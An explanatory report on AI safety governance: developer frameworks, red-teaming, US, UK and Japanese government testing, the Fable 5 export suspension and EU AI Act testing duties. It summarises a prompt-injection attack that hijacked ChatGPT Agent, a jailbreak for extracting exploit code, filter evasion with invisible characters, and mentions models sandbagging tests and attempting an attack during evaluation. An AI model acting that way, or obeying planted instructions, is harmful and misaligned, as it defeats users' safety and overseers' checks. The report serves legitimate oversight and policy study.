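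### How frameworks tie test results to safeguards

A frontier safety framework sets out in advance what a developer will do if a model has a dangerous ability. The developer defines a capability threshold, tests the model against it, and applies stronger safeguards if the model has or might have crossed it. In red-teaming, experts first try to get the model to demonstrate the ability, preferably with its safeguards off, and attackers then test whether the safeguards block access to it.

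Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to make new weapons. For the lower threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers, access controls, red-teaming, bug bounties and protection against theft of the model's weights.

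Anthropic went further in the first version of the policy, in 2023, by promising to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, of February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But every developer can make this argument at the same time, and then no developer stops at any threshold. Anthropic still promises to delay, if necessary, when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when all its relevant competitors can show strong safety measures.

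OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also link thresholds to safeguards, but they distribute the powers differently.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who assesses the risk | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report | The Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation | Staff who prepare a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable |
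| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | An internal governance body |
| Who can overrule | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some reports | The board can reverse a decision | Not specified |
| What the board sees | The report, the decision and internal feedback, after approval | Whatever its safety committee asks for | No defined role for the board of Alphabet, Google's parent |

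The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body meant to protect Anthropic's public mission. Anthropic needs approval from the Trust and the company's board only when it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create. Otherwise, both learn of the decision after the executives have made it. But the Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

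OpenAI's framework gives its board the clearest power to overrule a release decision, but directors can use it only if they learn of a problem in time. Anthropic's directors receive the documents automatically. A board could reasonably ask for both the power to overrule and automatic access to the documents, along with a list of severe findings that are unresolved on the day of release.

### Thresholds that changed as models came closer

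In March 2025 Anthropic defined a threshold for models able to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer has an entry-level threshold for AI research. A model crosses the remaining threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress dramatically accelerates, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic takes dramatic acceleration to mean progress at double the earlier rate.

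Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. Under the July wording, steady progress does not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic says it intends the threshold to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, but has found it hard to put into practice. It had also gone beyond the old rule by promising a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

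In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded its self-replication threshold to a "checkpoint" that triggers more testing, because it no longer thought the ability, at the level first defined, required stronger safeguards. On 26 May 2026, two weeks before releasing Fable 5, it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

These dates do not prove that Anthropic moved a threshold to avoid crossing it, because a definition's faults often become obvious only when a model gets close to meeting it. Anthropic also publishes each change with a short explanation, but readers can't tell from a changelog whether a model would have crossed the old threshold. A company could show this by reporting its next results under both the old and new definitions.

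### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its "ASL-3" protections, stronger safeguards that it had not used before. In its announcement, the company said it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but could not rule this out as it had done for every earlier model.

In one of the tests behind the decision, people drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the system card, those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent, and those who had Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. Anthropic released Sonnet 4, the smaller model, under its existing standard. For Opus 4, it added classifiers that block help with such weapons and tighter controls to stop anyone from copying the weights.

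The test results therefore changed the conditions of release but did not delay it indefinitely. Anthropic acted because it could not rule out the risk, which is more cautious than waiting for proof. This also meant that it did not have to settle a difficult scientific question before the launch.

Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard that was about to apply, so that it no longer required protecting the weights against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal them. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. The argument is plausible, but the change also made the standard easier to meet.

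Outsiders could attack the public classifiers, but they could not read the plans, check the grading or inspect the security controls. Anthropic had good reason to keep the plans secret, though an independent expert could have graded a sample of them in confidence.

### One model released as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has more permissive safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In most Claude applications, questions flagged by Fable's cybersecurity safeguards go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and those flagged by its biology safeguards go to Opus 5, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable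 5.2* explains.

Anthropic introduced this arrangement with Fable 5 in June, less than three months after it had judged no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It deliberately set the safeguards to catch some harmless requests so that it could release the model quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

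For the November release, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biological threshold, CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the system card, quotes the results of one exercise in which teams used the model on two scientific scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was.

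These results suggest that the model is a capable research assistant with poor scientific judgement, which supports Anthropic's decision. However, the time savings are estimates by graders and participants, not measurements against teams working without the model. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what score would have reversed it. Without an answer, readers of the next system card won't know how close any higher scores are to the threshold.

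Mowshowitz objects more strongly to Anthropic's judgement that the model had not crossed the AI research threshold. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. On 10 November, the day after the release, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy does not require a pause in this case, but an outside reviewer must examine any Risk Report on such a model that Anthropic publishes with significant redactions. Anthropic also plans to improve its internal red team until it is better at finding potential jailbreaks than all its bug-bounty participants combined.

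A system card can record such decisions. In its *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had crossed the lower biological threshold but not the higher one. The company kept Fable 5's biological safeguards and accepted that its cyber classifiers would block some harmless work. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cyber evaluations. A reader can follow how the evidence led to the safeguards. A full record would also name the people who decided, the options they rejected, any internal objections, and the result that would have changed their minds.

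Outsiders can query Fable 5.2, but when a question goes to an older model, they don't learn what Fable could have answered. They also can't check how many attacks the classifiers miss, how carefully Anthropic vets applicants for Mythos, or whether executives overrode an objection. Anthropic's Risk Reports explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted versions. But the reports appear only every three to six months, so a model may already be in use when one covers it. Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones.

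### What a company that buys a model can test

As a deployer, the pharmacy can attack its whole product in the languages its customers speak, and it is often better placed to do this than the developer, who has never seen its database. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026), from the IT company Infosys, recommends attacks that fit the application's field and retesting whenever the application's structure changes. It also cites research in which disguised text, such as prompts containing invisible characters, got past some widely used filters in up to 100 per cent of attempts, so a deployer should also attack any filter it buys.

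If the pharmacy builds on Fable 5.2, it has to test more than one model, because a customer's question about a dangerous overdose might trigger the biology safeguards and an older model might then answer. Anyone who connects their own software to Fable must set up this fallback themselves, so the pharmacy should test with the fallback on and off, and when the model changes partway through a conversation. It also needs to know that Anthropic keeps data from Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, because the conversations may contain prescriptions.

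The pharmacy must trust the developer on most of the rest. It can't examine the training data, repeat the tests for weapons knowledge, or confirm that the developer corrected the cause of a flaw. It can ask in the contract for notice before the model or its safeguards change, a fixed version to test, a summary of known weaknesses, and a named contact for reporting flaws. A small customer may not get all of these, in which case it must rely more on its own database limits.

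### Red-teaming in the NIST framework

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which the agency published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It divides the work into four functions. For the pharmacy, they would work roughly as follows:

- *Govern* assigns responsibility, including for risks from suppliers. The pharmacy names who may accept a remaining risk.
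- *Map* describes the setting and the people whom the system could harm. The pharmacy writes its threat model here.
- *Measure* tests and tracks the risks. Most red-teaming belongs here, and the framework recommends involving independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system.
- *Manage* decides what to do about the results. The pharmacy chooses whether to proceed and whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each risk, and it documents what remains.

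NIST's AI Risk Management Framework places testing under *Measure* and decisions about whether to deploy a system under *Manage*. A company that tests its systems but has given nobody the authority to stop a launch will produce findings that don't lead to decisions. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI recommends red-teaming for several risks, but cautions that the results may need further analysis before an organisation bases decisions on them.

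The framework sets no limit on how many leaks the pharmacy can accept, because NIST leaves risk tolerance to each organisation. This makes the framework usable by a hospital or a bank, but it also lets a careless company set a lenient limit and still follow every step. NIST doesn't certify that a company has followed the framework, so companies that want a certificate use standards such as ISO/IEC 42001.

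### Testing the board's own assumptions

The board has usually approved the project by the time a red team attacks the chatbot. In *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, Janssen (2026) proposes red-teaming the assumptions behind that approval. The pharmacy's directors may have assumed that the chatbot would halve the number of phone calls, that a pharmacist would check doubtful answers, and that they could change supplier within a month. A red team would list these assumptions, state what would prove each one false, and grade the evidence as documented, tested, inferred, asserted, contradicted or unknown. If the supplier refused to provide information, the team would report the "unknown" grade as a finding.

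Under Janssen's rules for independence, the board's audit committee, or a similar independent committee, commissions the testing, and the executives who proposed the project cannot narrow the scope of the testing. Management may correct factual errors but not rewrite the findings. The testers may not have a financial interest in whether the project goes ahead. The board then records whether it approves, approves with conditions, defers, redesigns or rejects the project, and what would lead it to reconsider.

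Nobody has yet shown that this method leads to better decisions. Janssen presents it as an untested design and suggests trials, including one of whether independent reviewers give the same assumption the same grade. The work is also expensive, so Janssen would reserve it for major commitments. A pharmacy adding a small chatbot could borrow the list of assumptions and spend an afternoon on it.

Janssen distinguishes this from governance red-teaming, which tests whether a company's oversight works under pressure. The pharmacy could try a small version by entering a fictitious severe finding in its register two weeks before launch, with only the audit committee aware. The committee would see who changes the finding's severity rating, how long it goes without an owner, and whether it appears in the summary the chief executive signs.

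## Government testing before release

A government that wants to test an unreleased model needs the developer's consent or a law that compels access, because it owns neither the model nor the computers it runs on. The American and British institutes rely on consent, which lets them test models before the public can use them but leaves the company to decide what to do about their findings. In June 2026 the US government forced two models off the market, using export-control law rather than its testing programme.

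### How CAISI tests a company's model

The main American tester is CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's NIST. It made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had also renegotiated the older partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

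A testing agreement has to settle which models the company will supply, in what form, and what the testers may tell others. NIST's announcement gives only an outline. CAISI may test models before release, assess them again afterwards and do joint research with the developer. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which gives a government an advantage over any private red team. Much of the information needed to judge whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon, for example, is secret, and even the test questions could reveal what the government worries about. Cleared staff can ask these questions on a secure system and compare the answers with what weapons specialists know. Evaluators from several agencies take part and regularly send feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national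 security experts that CAISI convenes.

The testers then report their findings to the developer. NIST writes that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so a company may fix a flaw, accept it or dispute it. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly published evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, though the 2024 agreements did not require publication.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. The total shows that companies do hand over their models, but not how many of the tests took place before a release, how many found a serious problem, or whether any of them delayed a launch.

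### A flaw that government testers found

In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. CAISI had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. The flaws looked harmless at first because other protections blocked attempts to exploit them, but the testers then combined them with planted text that hijacked the agent.

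The combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI reported fixing the flaws within one business day.

Testing the model alone or running an ordinary penetration test would have missed this attack, because it required both a software flaw and a model that could be manipulated. The account comes from the developer, which had an incentive to stress how quickly it acted. But the account includes the product, the tester, the type of attack, the success rate and the time to a fix, far more than the public knows about most of the other evaluations.

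### Money and independence

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If the centre did its 40 evaluations in the 20 months after the first agreements and spent its whole budget on them, each would have cost about $400,000, including computing time and pay for specialists in hacking, biology and weapons. A centre with so little money will tend to rely on developers for computing power and technical help.

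The government hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The centre has changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By August it had stopped publishing its evaluations, and members of Congress were asking why.

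In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

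Some critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money. Both could happen. Nobody has shown that an evaluation was altered, but outsiders can't check while the centre publishes nothing. Regular publication, even of short summaries, would answer the critics better than a promise of independence.

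### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3, on testing before release, gives the main work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had 60 days to complete it. They were to consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary through the director of NIST. The section doesn't name CAISI. The table follows the text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

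| Clause | What it provides | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3(a) | A classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination after consulting other officials | Where the threshold lies |
| 3(b)(i) | Developers can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered | How soon they get an answer, and whether they can contest it |
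| 3(b)(ii) | Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to "other trusted partners", with protection for secrets and intellectual property | What happens if the testers find a serious problem |
| 3(b)(iii) | Developers and the government work together to choose trusted partners for early access | Who qualifies |
| 3(c) | Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models | Whether some other law does |

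The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, although press reports often describe them as a period before public release. If those partners get the model a few weeks before everyone else, the government may have more than a month to find a flaw before the public can exploit it. Thirty days is about 21 working days, just over the 20 in the European Union's code of practice. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer that offered five would also meet the order's terms.

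The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model: a major developer may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short. It also points out that the order provides no new money. Companies that take part may face more probing questions about their training data, model design and red-team results. If federal systems hold sensitive details of several frontier models, those systems become a more attractive target for spies.

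Clause 3(c) prevents officials from citing section 3 as authority for a licence, but it doesn't ban licensing altogether. Officials keep the powers that Congress has granted elsewhere, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days after the president signed the order.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on Tuesday 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for vetted organisations doing defensive security work. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic doesn't say how many of those hours each group contributed.

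The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could access either model. The letter did not order the company to cut off Americans, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a method Amazon researchers had found for getting around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports Anthropic's tests of other models on the same material. Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, could find the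 same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit demonstration.

If those tests are right, the technique gave an attacker almost nothing new. But the tests are Anthropic's own, and the company had a commercial interest in the result. The government has not published an assessment that would let anyone compare the two views.

On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that talks with Anthropic had led to "significant progress" and that the company had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). About 100 organisations regained access, Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick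 lifted the controls on both models. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users.

Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers tested two versions of its safeguards against the Amazon technique, from before and after it added its classifier, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought even the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the government needed to withdraw the model. The centre may have reached that view only after the letter, or officials may have had other reasons that they did not make public.

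Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, testified to Congress in July that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reported. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. He also confirmed that no interagency review had taken place, and said the law did not require one for this kind of letter.

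Skipping the review let the department act within days, which would matter a great deal if a jailbreak were helping criminals attack a power grid. But Nextgov reported that the NSA was using Mythos and was among the users the order affected. If other departments had seen the draft, one of them might have pointed this out.

The pre-launch testers had looked mainly for a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic had warned that narrower ones probably existed. But nobody had publicly agreed beforehand how serious a narrow jailbreak would have to be to justify withdrawing the model. When one was found, Anthropic treated it as a minor fault, while the government treated it as a national security matter.

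### Was access to the model an export?

The June letter was an "is-informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters to chip makers about sales to China. This time it gave two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

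The main legal difficulty is that people who use Fable receive its answers, not the model. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that at least some legislators thought existing law did not cover it. A rule about particular countries is also a weak basis for restricting all foreign nationals.

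Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's possible reply that giving foreign laboratories access to a model could amount to handing over the technology, since they might question it millions of times and train their own on the answers, a practice called distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because export rules already exclude the machine-readable form of a program from this kind of control, even though an engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown is doubtful about the law but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government's concern a factual basis.

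A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, so companies still don't know whether it could lawfully impose such controls again. Kessler told Congress that developers who avoid the order's voluntary route now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal".

That makes the route less voluntary than its wording suggests. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that it would first release three GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, at the government's request, after showing officials what the models could do. It called this a short-term step and said it didn't want government access reviews to become the long-term default.

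Anthropic went further by promising the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. For these models, it also promised staff to work alongside government evaluators and a share of its computing power. This would help a centre with a $10 million budget, but it would also make the testers more dependent on the company they are testing. Anthropic still wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts, and it argues that the June directive did not meet that standard.

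Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) proposes public guidance as a smaller remedy that the department could have adopted at once. The guidance would explain what the threat was, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models might have the same weakness.

### The framework nobody outside has read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework around the order's 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August and said a meeting with industry would follow the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

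The framework's text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then a coalition from the left and right was asking for its release. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favoured large companies, which had seen the rules in a preview that mostly left out open-source developers. A company that knows what the government will measure can prepare for the test, while a smaller rival may learn late in development that its model is covered.

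Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records on the government's AI evaluation framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little of the framework, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September about further documents, but the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director has since declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

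### Who should set the standard and who should apply it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. The order's text is less clear. It assigns "such a determination" to the director immediately after mentioning the threshold, then lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether their model qualifies. But it names no other official to decide which models qualify, so the federation's reading is a natural one.

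The NSA decides whether a model is covered, and so whether the government asks for it early, but the agency may also be eager to use the model itself. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff.

The federation's remedy is to use federally funded research centres as assessors. These non-profit organisations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term contracts. They have secure buildings and experienced staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what those organisations do.

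This would make assessors more independent of the developer than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already funds several of them. A research centre might hesitate to tell a major customer that its threshold made no sense. The problem would be smaller if assessors also reported to an inspector general or a congressional committee. Even without that, a second team repeating the measurements would catch ordinary errors, such as a test run on the wrong version.

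There is a good case for keeping some of the process secret. If the government published its test tasks, developers could train models to do badly on them and so stay below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services would learn which attacks American officials fear most. An additional assessor would also need time to read the evidence, run tests and write a report, while companies release new models every few months. The federation accepts that its proposal would add time and cost but considers both manageable.

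These arguments apply to the tasks and the detailed results, but they are much weaker for the procedure. Without helping attackers, the government could publish who decides, how long a decision takes, how a developer can challenge it, what broad kinds of ability count, and how many models it has designated. Developers too small to attend a White House meeting would then at least know what to expect. The government could also let cleared experts from outside the NSA examine the secret part.

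### Britain and Japan

The British government founded UK AISI in 2023 and described it as a research body, not a regulator. Companies give it access to their models voluntarily, as they do with CAISI, and this sometimes includes unreleased models with the safeguards turned off.

The British institute now publishes much more than the American one. Within four weeks of Mythos 5.2's release, it published findings on how the model behaved under monitoring. It also published its investigation of the attack that the earlier Mythos 5 attempted during a test. Neither was flattering to Anthropic, which continued to supply models. This is some evidence that an institute can depend on a company's goodwill and still publish bad news about its products, although nobody outside knows what the institute has agreed to leave out.

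Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in 2024 within its Information-technology Promotion Agency, focuses more on testing methods. In September 2024 it published a red-teaming guide for organisations that develop or provide AI systems. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic. The two announced joint work on how to evaluate models, but not a standing arrangement to test each new model before release.

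| | CAISI, now CAISSI | UK AISI | Japan's institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Voluntary agreements with five leading developers, often to models with reduced safeguards | Voluntary, including to unreleased models with safeguards off | Voluntary cooperation, mainly on methods |
| Publication | Published evaluations until 2026, then stopped | Publishes selected findings and names models | Publishes guides and methods |
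| Power to stop a release | None of its own, but its parent department can try to use export controls | None | None |

All three belong to an international network that also includes Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance on good evaluation practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Daws (2026) reported in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that the British institute issued further technical guidance in October on gaps in the testing of frontier models.

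Common methods would make it easier for a country with little access to rely on another's results, but only if the institute with access shares what it finds. A Japanese official deciding whether hospitals should use a new American model can read any British findings on it. To learn what the American testers found, the official would have to ask them privately or rely on the developer's summary.

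## Laws that require developers to test and disclose

CAISI and UK AISI can test a model only if its developer agrees, and neither can make the developer publish the results. European Union law, however, requires developers of the most capable models to test them adversarially and document the findings. California, New York and Illinois mainly require large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. None of these duties would apply to the pharmacy, because it trains no model of its own, but it can read the published documents before choosing a supplier.

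### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Article 55 covers those with "systemic risk", which roughly means that a model is among the most capable available and could do harm across the EU market. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks
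- assess and reduce those risks at EU level
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, one-tenth of the general threshold in Executive Order 14110. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate a model below the Act's threshold as posing systemic risk.

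Adversarial testing is therefore compulsory for these models. But Article 55 doesn't specify how many attacks are enough, who should carry them out, or which results should stop a release. Technical standards may eventually settle some of these questions.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider for refusing to give it access to a model, among other offences. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

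By early December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for only four months. It must gather evidence and hear the company before imposing a fine, so there had been little time to learn how strictly it would interpret the article. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These systems must withstand attacks, including inputs designed to fool them. Regulation 2026/1744 revised the timetable for several of these duties (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay doesn't affect Article 55.

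### How the code of practice tells developers to test

Providers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following a voluntary code that the Commission published on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Its safety chapter is far more detailed than the article. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists four risks that signatories must always examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful people. Signatories must also search for other systemic risks themselves.

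Signatories must complete a full assessment before they put a model on the market. Some of the testing must be open-ended so that testers can find unexpected behaviour. The code lists red-teaming as one suitable method, alongside question sets, simulations and "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. Signatories have some choice in how they measure a model's capabilities, but if their case for release depends on safeguards, they must test those safeguards under attack.

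Every evaluation has to meet three standards. *Internal validity* means the result is accurate for the test setting, *external validity* means it is a reasonable guide to behaviour elsewhere, and *reproducibility* means others can obtain the same result. The code suggests ways to demonstrate them, such as large enough samples, repeated runs and close reading of transcripts. A company that ran three rounds of 300 tries and reported only the round that found no problems would have trouble demonstrating internal validity.

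Testers must also try hard enough to draw out what the model can do. They must match the skill of the attackers in the risk scenario and give the model the tools it is likely to have once deployed. If the scenario involves criminals who can fine-tune the model, prompting alone is not enough. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms, which is more likely if it can tell it is being tested.

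The code is unusually specific about the resources testing teams need. They need relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field. They should have enough computing power to repeat long tests and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal calculations and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also have enough time, usually at least 20 business days.

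The code lets each signatory set its own threshold for acceptable risk, as companies do in their own frameworks. The signatory must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain which are acceptable. It must also allow a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that fail. If the risk is unacceptable, it must not proceed until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. However, a regulator receives the unredacted policy and can ask whether the signatory followed it.

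### What the regulator reads

The main document is the Model Report, which a signatory sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It contains:

- how the developer built the model, how it expects people to use it, and how it intends the model to behave
- all evaluation results needed to understand the systemic risks, with the tasks, the scoring and the methods used to draw out the model's abilities
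- at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- a comparison of the risks with and without the safeguards
- the access and resources that internal and outside testers received
- any available reports by outside evaluators
- the reasons for proceeding, and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold

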